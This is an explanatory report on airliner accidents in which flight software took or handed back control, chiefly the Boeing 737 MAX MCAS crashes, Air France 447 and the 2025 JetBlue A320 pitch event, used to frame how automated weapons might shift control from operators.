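# Aviation accidents in which the aircraft's systems took or gave back control, and what they show about armed systems

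## How an airliner is controlled and what its computers sense

Pilots and computers share control of a modern airliner, and in several accidents the aircraft's own systems took some control from the pilots or gave it back during the flight. On two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, a software function moved the tail to push the nose down while the pilots were trying to climb. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020). On Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that fell into the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people on board, the autopilot disconnected and left two copilots to fly by hand. Airbus aircraft also have functions that block some of the pilot's commands, and these have been involved in accidents too.

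These cases matter outside aviation because some weapons have software that can take over the decision to fire or return it to a human operator. How far the comparison holds depends on technical details of the crashes, which take a little aerodynamics to understand.

### Angle of attack and stall

A wing makes lift by meeting the oncoming air at a slight angle, called the angle of attack. People easily confuse this with how high the nose points. The UK regulator, the CAA, suggests that pilots compare where the aircraft is pointing with where it is moving. An aircraft climbing steadily along a path of nearly 5 degrees, with its nose 5 degrees above the horizon, has a small angle of attack. If it flies slowly and level with its nose still 5 degrees up, the angle is much larger.

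A wing's lift increases with its angle of attack up to a critical value. Beyond that, the air stops following the wing's upper surface and the wing loses much of its lift. This is a stall. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose and lose height, which may not be possible close to the ground. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, points out that pilots rehearse the response (nose down, add power) until it is almost automatic.

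A wing can stall at any airspeed. In a steep turn, for instance, it stalls at a higher speed because it has to carry more load, so the FAA's *Angle of Attack Awareness* leaflet treats an angle-of-attack indicator as a more reliable guide than airspeed. Airline pilots nevertheless fly mostly by airspeed. The A330 does not show them the angle of attack directly, according to the French investigators' account of flight 447, the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). At cruising height and Mach 0.8, only about 1.5 degrees separate normal flight from the stall warning, but this margin looks like a comfortable 40 knots on the speed display.

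### Elevator and stabiliser trim

Forces at the tail raise and lower the nose. The horizontal tail of a 737 is a small wing called the stabiliser, which pivots as a whole. The elevators are hinged to the stabiliser and are moved by the control column or the autopilot (Boeing, 2022). When the pilot pulls the column back, the elevators tilt up, the air pushes the tail down and the nose rises. The effect is quick, and it lasts as long as the pilot keeps pulling.

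Pilots trim an aircraft so that they don't have to keep pulling on the control column. They turn the stabiliser to an angle at which the aircraft holds its attitude with no hands on the column. The tail normally pushes downwards to balance the aircraft. Tilting the stabiliser's front edge down increases that push and raises the nose, and tilting it up does the opposite, according to *movable stabilizer* (2019), a post on the specialist blog satcom.guru. On the 737 the stabiliser travels through about 17 degrees. A single electric motor drives it, on command from thumb switches on the pilots' control wheels, from the autopilot, or from automatic functions such as MCAS, the one involved in the MAX crashes. The crew can cut power to the motor with a pair of cutout switches and still turn the stabiliser with a hand wheel and cables.

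The elevator and stabiliser both push the tail up or down, so their effects add up. If the stabiliser moves too far towards nose-down, the pilot can hold the nose up by pulling back on the column, but this uses part of the elevator's travel, and every further degree of nose-down trim uses more. The elevator is the smaller surface and its travel is limited. If the trim continues, the column will eventually be fully back, or too heavy to pull any further, and the nose will still drop.

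On the 737 MAX, MCAS turned the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, so one full movement took about nine seconds. The FAA found that MCAS added each movement to the last regardless of where the stabiliser already stood, and that several together produced an error in trim which the crew "could not counter using only elevator control". In a simulator test in December 2018, two such movements without correction made the column "too heavy" to move. This result comes second-hand from the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*, which cites a Seattle Times account of the investigators' report, but it fits the FAA's finding.

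Control surfaces have more effect in faster air, so the same trim error pitches the aircraft harder at higher speed. The pilot may not be able to correct the error with the hand wheel. When the stabiliser is far towards nose-down and the pilot is pulling against it, the air loads on the stabiliser and elevator combine on the screw that turns the stabiliser, making the wheel very hard to move (satcom.guru, 2019).

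### Autopilot, fly-by-wire and control laws

An autopilot holds a height, a heading or a programmed route by moving the same control surfaces the pilot does. It works only from sensor data and the targets the crew has entered. Pilots can switch it off with a button or, on the 737, by forcing the column or pressing the trim switches.

The autopilot can also switch itself off. On the A330, two computers run the autopilot, the automatic thrust and the flight director, a pair of bars on the pilot's display that show which way to steer. If the computers don't have valid data from at least two of the aircraft's three air data units, the autopilot disconnects with a red message and an alarm that sounds like a cavalry charge, according to the BEA. The thrust stays locked at its last value until a pilot sets it by hand.

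Fly-by-wire is a separate system that operates even when the pilot flies by hand. On the 737, cables and hydraulics transmit the pilot's pull on the control column to the elevators. On the A330, the pilot moves a small side-stick that sends electrical signals to five flight control computers, which calculate where each surface should go. Airbus calls the rules for this calculation control laws, and there are three main ones.

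| Control law | What pushing or pulling the stick commands | Protection against leaving the safe range |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | How sharply the flight path curves up or down (the load factor) | Limits on pitch, bank, load factor, high speed and angle of attack |
| Alternate | The same as in normal law | Fewer limits, none on angle of attack; a stall warning instead |
| Direct | The position of the elevators | No limits; a stall warning only |

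In normal law, the A330 cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back, because the computers keep the angle of attack below the stall value. In alternate law, holding the stick fully back can stall the aircraft, although the stick feels the same and the aircraft responds to it in pitch in much the same way.

Bad data can make the aircraft switch from one control law to another. The flight control computers normally use the middle of three airspeed values. If one value strays too far from the others, the computers discard it and average the remaining two. If those two then differ by too much, the computers reject both and the aircraft switches to alternate 2, a version of alternate law in which sideways movements of the stick also act directly on the surfaces that roll the aircraft. The same switch happens if the agreed airspeed falls by more than 30 knots within one second.

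### The sensors

An angle-of-attack vane is a small fin on the side of the fuselage that swings into line with the airflow, like a weathercock. Devices inside it measure how far it has turned. The 737 MAX has two vanes, one on each side of the nose.

An airliner's computers work out airspeed from two pressures. A pitot probe, a forward-facing tube, senses the total pressure of the oncoming air, and static sensors on the fuselage sense the pressure of the surrounding air. The difference between the two gives the airspeed, and the static pressure alone gives the altitude. The A330 has six static sensors and three pitot probes, which are electrically heated to keep ice out.

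A radio altimeter measures height by sending a radio signal downwards and timing the echo, which gives the distance to whatever lies directly below. It is useful only at low height, mainly for automatic landings and for warnings that the ground is close.

Air data units turn these raw measurements into the figures that pilots and computers use, so one bad input can make many outputs wrong. The BEA gives the example of an A330 at 35,000 feet and Mach 0.8, where a blocked pitot probe lowers the measured Mach number to 0.3. The indicated airspeed falls from 272 knots to 97, the altitude reads about 300 feet low, and a 30-knot headwind appears as a 249-knot tailwind.

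On the 737, the units check the vane by monitoring its electrical circuit, so they detect a broken wire at once. But if a bird has bent the vane, or a repair shop has calibrated it wrongly, the circuit still works, and the units send the false angle to the other computers labelled "valid". The FAA calls this "valid erroneous" data.

Comparing several sensors can reveal a wrong reading, but the two aircraft differ in how many they can compare. One has three airspeed readings, so two that agree can outvote the third. The 737, which dates from the 1960s, has a left side and a right side, each with its own sensors, displays and flight control computer. When the sides disagree there is no majority, and Barshi and colleagues note that the crew has to work out which one is right.

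### What the crew hears, sees and feels

The 737's stick shaker is a motor with an off-centre weight that rattles the control column to warn the pilots when the measured angle of attack comes near the stall. Each side has its own shaker, but the columns are linked, so both pilots can feel either one. The shaker uses the angle measured by the vanes, so a vane that reads too high can set it off while the aircraft is flying normally, and it keeps shaking loudly for as long as the false reading lasts. The A330 warns of a stall with a voice that calls "STALL, STALL", followed by a cricket sound and a warning light.

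Other alerts on the 737 appear when the two sides' readings conflict: IAS DISAGREE for airspeed, ALT DISAGREE for altitude and AOA DISAGREE for the angle-of-attack vanes. A Master Caution light draws attention to faults shown on other panels. On the A330, a central screen lists faults as text.

US rules require alerts to help the crew identify the problem and choose the right action, even when several arrive together. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) records that in both MAX crashes a single false angle of attack reading set off the stick shaker, the airspeed alert and the altitude alert at nearly the same time. None of the three indicated that the vane was the cause.

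### Hazard classes and redundancy

Early in the design, engineers classify each way a system can fail by how bad the result would be. The class limits how often the failure may happen and largely determines how many sensors a function gets. The current scale is in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance document for manufacturers.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour, roughly |
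|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too burdened to perform reliably, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

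These are averages over the whole life of an aircraft type. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, the scale would allow a given major failure up to 30 times a year, a hazardous one about once every three years, and a catastrophic one less than once every three centuries.

The catastrophic class has an extra rule that no single failure may cause the event, however unlikely that failure is. Designers therefore need redundancy. If one sensor fails once in 100,000 hours and a second fails independently at the same rate, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. That figure is wrong if the failures aren't independent, as when ice blocks two probes at once, so the FAA counts failures with a common cause as a single failure. The major class has no such rule, so a design in which one faulty sensor triggers the failure can pass if the sensor is reliable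 enough.

Choosing the right class is therefore important, and the choice often includes a guess about how the crew will respond. The FAA considers it unfeasible at present to quantify the probability of crew error. If the signs of a failure are recognisable and the response does not overload the crew, the analysis may assume that the crew will carry it out. In its guidance, the FAA also tells manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise the signs and have a reasonable chance of acting in time.

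The FAA certified the 737 MAX under the 1988 version of this document, which already combined numerical limits with the principle that a design must allow for failures. Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". The NTSB found that Boeing had assumed a timely response from the pilots when it chose this classification.

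## What counts as a system-initiated change of control

Boeing's assumption about the pilots concerned an event in which the aircraft moved its tail without a command from them. Read loosely, that description covers much of what an airliner does, including every small correction by an engaged autopilot. It needs to be narrower before anyone can apply it to other aircraft, let alone to weapons.

Control authority is the power to decide, at a given moment, what the control surfaces do or whether a weapon fires. It includes the power to overrule someone else's command, so a pilot whose autopilot is flying still holds a good deal of it: one press of a button ends the arrangement. A system-initiated change is a change of control authority that the machine begins because a programmed condition comes true, with no request from the operator. That condition, which a computer works out from sensor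 data, is the trigger. There are three kinds of change:

- In a takeover, the machine starts to act with authority the operator held, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX.
- In a hand-back, the machine stops acting and leaves the task to the operator, as the autopilot did on Air France 447.
- Under a limit, the operator still commands, but the machine refuses or alters commands beyond a boundary. An Airbus in normal law does this near the stall.

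### What the definition leaves out

When a pilot engages the autopilot, the change of control is not system-initiated, because the pilot chose it. If the autopilot later disconnects because its data have become unreliable, that change is system-initiated. Similarly, an operator who switches a weapon to automatic fire has handed over the decision to fire in advance, so a shot that follows is not a takeover, even if the operator did not expect it. It would be a takeover if the weapon had entered automatic mode by itself.

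Warnings are also excluded, since they change what the crew knows and leave the crew's power where it was.

A broken part can move a control surface without any change of authority. A 1996 NTSB record describes a flight from Detroit in an A320-family aircraft. Two elevator aileron computers (ELACs) control pitch and roll on these aircraft. At 37,000 feet, a message reported a pitch fault in the second ELAC, then cleared. A few minutes later there was an elevator fault, a pitch fault in the first ELAC and a switch to alternate law. The captain wrote in the log that the "pitch jumped +/- 100 feet", and maintenance data pointed to a sensor at one elevator, its wiring or the computer. The switch to alternate law was a system-initiated change because the designers had programmed the computers to make it after such failures, whereas the jumps were a fault that no programmed condition called for.

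A change of control still counts when the software works as designed but acts on false data. This is a false activation, in which the trigger condition is met but the danger is not real. Both 737 MAX crashes began with one.

### Five properties

Five questions describe any such change. The table applies them to the A330's autopilot when it disconnects for lack of valid air data.

| Property | Question | Autopilot disconnection on the A330 |
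|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which condition, computed from which sensors, starts the change? | Fewer than two of the three air data units supply valid data |
| Announcement | Does the operator learn that it has happened? | Yes, from a red message and an alarm |
| Amount | How much authority moves? | All of the autopilot's steering, though the flight control computers still interpret the stick |
| Reversibility | Can the operator undo it in time? | Only once enough valid data return |
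| Repetition | Can it happen again? | Yes, if the crew re-engages the autopilot and the data fail again |

A change of control can be announced more or less fully. Its trigger is hidden if the operator does not know that the trigger exists, does not know what sets it off, or cannot see when it activates. An alarm may solve only the last of these problems.

Whether an operator can reverse a change of control depends on the time available as well as on the switches provided. An off switch does not help an operator who needs ten seconds to find it if the damage occurs within five.

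### Borderline cases

The stick shaker counts as a warning because it does not move the elevators, although a false warning can be very distracting. Some aircraft also have a stick pusher, which pushes the control column forward when the wing comes too close to a stall. This counts as a brief takeover because the system lowers the nose itself, though the pilot can usually overpower it.

Collision-avoidance instructions are harder to classify. Airliners carry a system that tracks nearby aircraft and, if one comes too close, instructs the pilot to climb or descend. The rules require the pilot to obey within seconds, even if an air traffic controller has just said the opposite. The instruction creates a duty but leaves control authority with the pilot, even though the system is arguably making the decision. The pilot can still refuse an instruction that is plainly wrong, and a takeover would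 remove or weaken that power. On some Airbus aircraft the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre itself, which is a takeover because the aircraft leaves the selected altitude without needing the crew's approval.

An automatic drop to a lower control law is best described as a partial hand-back of control. The pilot can now give commands that the computers would have blocked, and the crew becomes responsible for avoiding a stall, but the computers still interpret the stick inputs. How much of the stall protection is lost varies between aircraft. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) describes a new pitch limit that still works in alternate law and delays a stall if the pilot holds the stick back for a long time. At the time of publication, 20% of the A320 fleet and none of the A330s had this enhancement.

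### JetBlue flight 1230

On 30 October 2025, the nose of an A320 dropped while the aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather, on its way from Cancún to Newark with 124 people on board. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice relaying preliminary US information, reports that the drop lasted about 4 to 5 seconds "before autopilot corrected" and "likely occurred during an ELAC switchover", in which one of the two ELAC computers takes over the elevators from the other.

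The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and the crew diverted to Tampa. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB's account, reproduced on the independent site NTSB Reports. JetBlue's service report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, records that the second ELAC had a pitch fault and that the autopilot stayed on. Using flight recorder data, the airline's engineers traced the movement to that computer and replaced it.

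According to one early account, the aircraft fell 14,500 feet in five minutes. A contributor to the safety engineers' mailing-list thread *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* pointed instead to the much shorter event the BEA described. The long descent presumably happened during the diversion to Tampa.

#### The recall

On 28 November Airbus told airlines to replace version L104 of the ELAC software with its predecessor, L103+, before the next flight. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) describes the worst case as an uncommanded elevator movement that could overload the aircraft's structure. The FAA and the European regulator, EASA, made the change mandatory the same day.

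Airbus (2025) reported that the order potentially affected around 6,000 aircraft, of which fewer than 100 still needed the work on 1 December. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates the repair at three hours of labour, or $255, for each of about 550 US aircraft.

Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) lists L104 under better availability of flight envelope protection. The software was meant to keep that protection working more of the time, but it may have exposed the aircraft to the kind of violent movement the protection exists to prevent.

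#### Sun, cosmic ray or neither

Airbus (2025) attributed the problem to "intense solar radiation", which it said may corrupt data critical to the flight controls. An energetic particle passing through a microchip can flip a bit, turning a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. But in *Expert comment*, Ryden and Dyer (2025), two radiation specialists at the University of Surrey, called the word "intense" puzzling. Radiation on 30 October was normal for that altitude. It rose to almost ten times normal on 11 November, nearly two weeks after the flight.

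Cosmic rays, which arrive constantly from outside the solar system, can also flip bits. *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, considers a cosmic ray the most plausible cause. It reports that Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator containing real aircraft computers and ruled out everything except radiation. This is an argument by elimination, so it could be wrong if Airbus didn't think to test the actual cause.

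The source of the particle matters less than why the aircraft reacted to it. In Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025), the physicist Matthew Owens observes that software can hardly change how particles strike a chip, so the older version presumably makes the resulting glitch harmless. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026), Daniels, an avionics software engineer, describes two ways to do this. Three channels may perform the same calculation and outvote a bad result, or the software may keep three copies of each critical value and repair whichever differs. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function without enough of this protection, but calls any explanation a guess for now.

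In the US investigation, the NTSB had the ELACs examined at their manufacturer, Thales, in France. Its latest published text describes the investigation as ongoing and gives no probable cause. The text cites a preliminary Airbus finding that identified a concern with the ELAC software design as "a possible contributing factor", and it does not mention radiation. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, is worded just as cautiously.

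AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that three passengers have sued JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, alleging that JetBlue knew of a recurring pitch change during ELAC switchovers. Their lawyers stress that the French notice lists a switchover but not radiation. This is weak support for their case, because the notice only repeats early information from the US and a bit flip could have caused the switchover.

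#### Did authority move?

Control did not pass between the crew and the aircraft. The pilots had given the steering to the autopilot, which kept it throughout, and they could have disconnected it at any moment. If there was a switchover, authority passed from one computer to another, and the pilots lost none of theirs. Nobody has identified a programmed condition under which the system was supposed to lower the nose. On present evidence, the event was a malfunction rather than a takeover, like the pitch jumps of 1996.

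Flight 1230 would count as a false activation rather than a malfunction if investigators found that the corrupted data had triggered a protective function, which then pushed the nose down as designed. That happened on Qantas 72 in 2008, when false angle-of-attack data led an A330's computers to pitch it down. The passengers would have felt no difference, but the remedy would change. A malfunction calls for computers that keep their own errors from spreading, whereas a false activation calls for a better trigger and perhaps a protective function with less authority.

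### The same command in different forms

In a hypothetical aircraft, software pushes the nose down by a fixed amount. The pilot can cancel the push by pulling back, but the elevator has only enough travel to cancel three pushes.

An announcement hardly matters if the system pushes the nose down only once, at cruising height. The pilot pulls back and the aircraft recovers. Anyone standing in the aisle may be hurt with or without a message, because nobody can read one and act on it within a second or two. JetBlue 1230 was roughly this kind of case, and the harm came from the size and suddenness of the movement. If the pilot could not cancel the push at all, the result would depend on how large it was and how much height remained.

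The push could also return every ten seconds, each time adding to the one before. If a message names the function, the pilot can switch it off after the first or second push. Without a message, the pilot pulls back, the nose comes up, and the problem seems to be over until the next push. The pilot can reverse each of the first three pushes this way, but when the fourth arrives, the elevator has no travel left to counter their combined effect. The pilot therefore has thirty seconds from the first push to discover that the function exists, work out what it is doing and find the switch that stops it.

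In the aircraft, most of the harm comes from repeated activations, which have time to build up because the system does not announce them. A weapon can do irreversible harm with a single activation, so announcing the change of control helps only if the operator still has time to stop the shot.

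## A takeover the crew did not know about: the 737 MAX

The hypothetical aircraft that kept pushing its own nose down was a simplified 737 MAX. On the real aircraft, MCAS could move the stabiliser repeatedly without any message to the pilots, and their manuals did not explain it. False angle-of-attack readings triggered it on three flights in late 2018 and early 2019, and two of those flights crashed. The flight recorders logged the trim position, which shows how much authority the aircraft took each time and how much the pilots regained.

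### Why Boeing added MCAS

The MAX is a development of the earlier 737 Next Generation (NG) and has larger engines in redesigned housings. According to the NTSB, Boeing's tests and analysis showed that the new engine installation would push the nose further up at a high angle of attack and medium speed. The pilot would have felt this in the control column. Certification rules do not allow the column to become lighter as the aircraft approaches a stall, because a pilot who is pulling too hard should feel more resistance.

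KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash, gives a second reason. The MAX had to handle so much like the NG that pilots could move from one to the other without simulator training. Boeing changed some of the aerodynamics and added MCAS as an extension of the Speed Trim System, an older function that moves the stabiliser during manual flight to help hold the speed the pilot has set.

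MCAS was a handling aid for unusual manoeuvres, such as a steep turn flown close to a stall. Boeing did not expect airline crews to encounter it in normal operation.

### How it worked as delivered

The sequence below combines the descriptions by KNKT and the NTSB. Flaps are the panels that extend from the wing for take-off and landing.

1. The pilot is flying by hand, with the autopilot off and the flaps fully retracted.
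2. A flight control computer compares the angle of attack, taken from one vane, with a threshold that depends on the Mach number.
3. If the angle is above the threshold, the computer trims the nose down. The size of the movement depends on the angle and the Mach number.
4. When the angle drops far enough, the computer moves the stabiliser back to where it started.
5. If the pilot presses the trim switches on the control wheel, the automatic movement stops or reverses at once, and MCAS resets.
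6. If the angle still reads too high 5 seconds after the pilot releases the switches, the computer trims the nose down again.

When the aircraft is really approaching a stall, the nose drops, the angle of attack falls and the sequence ends at step 4. If the vane always reads too high, the sequence does not end there, and steps 5 and 6 alternate for as long as the pilot keeps trimming.

Boeing based the reset on the assumption that a pilot who starts trimming will trim all the way back. If the pilot stops halfway, the next MCAS movement starts with the stabilizer further nose-down than the last one did. If the pilot leaves the trim switches alone, MCAS does not reset and moves the stabilizer only once, but the pilot has to hold the column back against that movement. Any pilot would press the switches to relieve a heavy column, and on these flights doing so also reset MCAS so that it could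 activate again.

Boeing also had to disable an older safeguard. On other 737s, pulling the column back interrupts any electrical command to trim the nose down. MCAS was designed to trim the nose down while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing suppressed this interruption when MCAS was active. A pilot trained on an earlier 737 could pull the column back as before, but the stabiliser would keep moving.

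### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

MCAS could originally move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also needed MCAS near the stall at low speed, where the stabiliser has to move further for the same effect. In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low Mach numbers, decreasing to 0.65 degrees at high ones.

An activation would have lasted about two seconds under the old limit, against more than nine under the new one. The stabiliser could move at most 4.2 degrees nose-down. Moving it that far would have taken seven uncorrected activations of the original size, but KNKT calculates that two of the larger ones were enough.

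Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff about the wider speed range and sent the agency an updated description of the system. But it did not update the stabiliser's safety assessment, so the FAA's flight control specialists may not have known how much authority MCAS had gained. The hazard class also stayed at "major", which allowed Boeing to keep relying on a single vane.

### The flight that landed

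On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar, on Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor of a Lion Air 737 MAX. The old sensor had been causing the speed and altitude displays on the captain's side to fail for two days. The new one read about 21 degrees too high, and the check after installation failed to reveal the error.

The aircraft left for Jakarta that evening as flight 043, with two pilots, five flight attendants and 182 passengers. A third pilot, travelling off duty, sat in the cockpit. The stick shaker started as the aircraft left the ground and continued for the whole flight, about 96 minutes. The captain compared the two pilots' displays with the standby instrument, concluded that the display on the captain's side was wrong and gave control to the first officer.

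The crew retracted the flaps and engaged the autopilot, which stayed on for about a minute. Once it was off, MCAS began to trim. The captain was reaching for the handbook when the off-duty pilot pointed out that the aircraft was diving. The first officer reported that the column was heavy, and later that it was too heavy to hold. By then the captain had noticed that whenever the first officer stopped trimming, the stabiliser moved nose-down by itself a few seconds later.

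The captain treated this as a runaway stabiliser, a known failure in which the trim motor runs without a command, and switched off the motor's power with the cutout switches. The movements stopped. A few minutes later the captain restored power, but the nose-down trim returned almost immediately, so the captain switched the power off again. The crew flew on to Jakarta, trimming with the hand wheel.

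The crew had found the remedy after about 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 MCAS activations. They reported the disagreeing speeds and altitudes to the engineers in Jakarta but did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches. The aircraft's log therefore lacked the two facts that would have been most useful to the next crew.

### Lion Air 610

The same aircraft took off from Jakarta the next morning with 189 people on board. The left vane was still reading 21 degrees too high, at one point showing 18 degrees while the right vane showed minus 3. The stick shaker started during take-off, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes.

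#### One cycle in numbers

The recorders give the stabiliser's position in units of roughly one degree. Zero is the nose-down limit, 4 is neutral, and higher numbers mean more nose-up trim.

Two minutes after take-off, the flaps finished retracting and MCAS started in the same second. In about 10 seconds it moved the trim nose-down from 6.1 units to 3.8. The captain then trimmed nose-up for 5 seconds and brought it back to 4.7, still 1.4 units below where it had started. The aircraft lost about 600 feet.

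The captain's trim was also slower than MCAS, at 0.18 units per second compared with 0.23. The captain would have had to hold the switch for about 13 seconds to undo the whole MCAS movement.

The table shows what would happen if the same exchange simply repeated. Only the first row was recorded.

| Activation | Trim at the start | After MCAS | After 5 seconds of pilot trim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
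| 2 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 0 (limit of travel) | |

With the 5-second pause, each cycle takes about 21 seconds. About 50 seconds after the first movement started, the trim would pass 1.5 units, the point at which flight 610 began to descend rapidly. It would reach its limit about 20 seconds after that. Real activations varied with speed and angle, and a pilot would probably trim for longer as the column grew heavier, so this is only an illustration. It shows how a pilot can respond every time, improve the trim every time, and still lose control of the aircraft in little more than a minute.

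#### Switching MCAS off by accident

MCAS did not activate a second time at this point because the captain had asked for the flaps to be extended again. It works only with the flaps retracted, so extending them disabled it for more than two minutes, though the crew did not know they had disabled anything. The crew then retracted the flaps. The cockpit recorder captured no discussion of the decision, and MCAS resumed as soon as the flaps were in.

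KNKT counted at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs from the pilots between then and the end of the recording, about six and a half minutes later. The captain countered the first 21 activations, which by KNKT's timings added up to roughly a minute and a half of nose-down trim, with about two minutes of nose-up trim. After these corrections the trim was usually above 5 units, and the aircraft stayed near 5,000 feet. Meanwhile the first officer was working through the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which did not address the trim.

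#### The last minute

The captain then asked the first officer to take control but did not mention the constant trimming. KNKT could not determine why. The captain may not have realised how much trimming the aircraft needed, or may have expected the first officer to notice.

| Seconds before the recording ended | MCAS nose-down | First officer nose-up | Trim recorded | Pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
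| 54 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4, then 3.5 | |
| 39 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds, in two presses | 2.9, then 3.4 | 65 pounds |
| 27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 | 82 pounds |
| 11 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 | 93 pounds |

In these four activations, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed it up for 10. US rules allow a design to require at most 75 pounds (34 kg) of pull from a pilot using two hands, and only for a short time. The first officer's pull peaked at 103 pounds (47 kg), but the aircraft still descended. MCAS had activated again by the time the recording stopped.

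The two pilots differed by only a few seconds in how long they pressed the thumb switch. KNKT links this difference to the first officer's training record, which mentions difficulties in handling the aircraft. But the first officer also took over in the middle of a cycle that neither pilot had described aloud.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302

Flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. The account below comes from the *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB). Just after take-off, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right vane's never exceeded 15.3. The NTSB concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the left vane.

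The stick shaker started. The captain engaged the autopilot on the third attempt, but the false angle had corrupted the minimum speed calculated for the left side. The autopilot lowered the nose to reach that speed, the aircraft began to descend, and the autopilot disconnected after about half a minute. The flaps, which the captain had ordered retracted, were fully up four seconds later. The false angle had been present for over a minute. Once the autopilot had handed back control and the flaps were up, the last two conditions for MCAS to take over were met.

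| Time since MCAS first started | Event | Trim |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | First activation, 9 seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 0:14 | Captain trims nose-up for about 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 0:22 | Second activation, which the captain interrupts after about 7 seconds and then trims against | 2.3 at the end |
| 0:38 | Crew most likely moves the cutout switches | 2.3 |
| 0:43 | Third command, with no power to the motor | no movement |
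| 3:11 | Two short electric trim inputs by the pilots | 2.3 |
| 3:21 | Fourth activation, about 5 seconds | 2.3 to 1.0 |
| 3:44 | Recording ends | |

The first officer had twice suggested cutting out the trim, and the captain agreed. When the computer issued its third command for more nose-down trim, the stabiliser did not move, which shows that the switches worked. But the stabiliser was still at 2.3 units, and the pilots had to pull with an average force of 94 pounds to keep the nose up. The nose rose when both pulled, but sank when one of them let go.

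The aircraft was also accelerating. The false angle-of-attack reading had made the left and right airspeeds disagree, so the flight management computer had stopped sending valid commands to the automatic throttle. The crew got no explicit alert about this, and the display kept showing the throttle system as armed when it should have shown a new mode. The engines stayed near take-off power and the speed passed the 340-knot limit. The first officer tried to trim by hand and reported that it was not working.

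After about two and a half minutes, the captain said "Put them up", and the cockpit recorder picked up a click like the sound of the cutout switches. Two short trim inputs followed. The flight recorder registers such inputs only when both switches are in the normal position, so the crew had almost certainly restored power, presumably to use the electric motor against the load. Five seconds after the second input, MCAS activated again. Within 3.5 seconds the nose went from half a degree above the horizon to nearly 8 degrees below it, and the pilots could not raise it again.

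### Three ways to hide a trigger

The remedy for a hidden trigger depends on what the operator is missing. If nobody has disclosed the function, the operator needs documentation. If the operator does not know the condition that triggers it, or cannot tell whether that condition is currently true, the operator needs both documentation and a display of the relevant data. If the operator only cannot see that the function has activated, an alert is enough.

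| | Lion Air 043 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence undisclosed | Yes | Yes | No, public for four months |
| Condition unknown | Yes | Yes | Partly: operators had been told about false angle readings, but the crew had to infer one |
| Activation invisible | Yes, until the captain recognised the pattern | Yes | No alert, but the crew soon suspected the trim |

The crew of Lion Air 610 did not know about the condition, which explains the episode with the flaps. A crew that knew could have extended the flaps deliberately and left them out. It might also have looked for the false angle reading, but the aircraft did not display the angle of attack. Boeing had intended the AOA DISAGREE alert to work on every MAX, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air had not chosen.

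The takeover was partly visible, because a large trim wheel beside each pilot's knee turns whenever the stabiliser moves. The pilots could see that something was trimming the aircraft, but not what or why. The older Speed Trim System turns the same wheel. On flight 610 the aircraft trimmed itself nose-down several times even while the flaps were out, presumably because of Speed Trim. KNKT adds that the stick shaker may have drowned out the sound of the wheel.

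The activations also looked different from the runaway stabiliser that pilots had learned to recognise, which typically keeps moving. MCAS stopped by itself after at most 10 seconds, or as soon as the pilot pressed the switches, and then did nothing for 5 seconds, so each correction seemed to work.

### Why the manuals left it out

In March 2016, Boeing decided to enlarge MCAS's authority and began discussing with the FAA whether to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual and from the list of differences between the NG and the MAX. The FAA agreed, although the meeting minutes do not record the reasoning. Its final report on pilot training for the MAX, in July 2017, did not list MCAS as a difference. Indonesia's aviation authority had heard about MCAS in April 2017, when its staff visited Boeing to validate the aircraft's certificate, but Lion Air's pilots had not heard about it.

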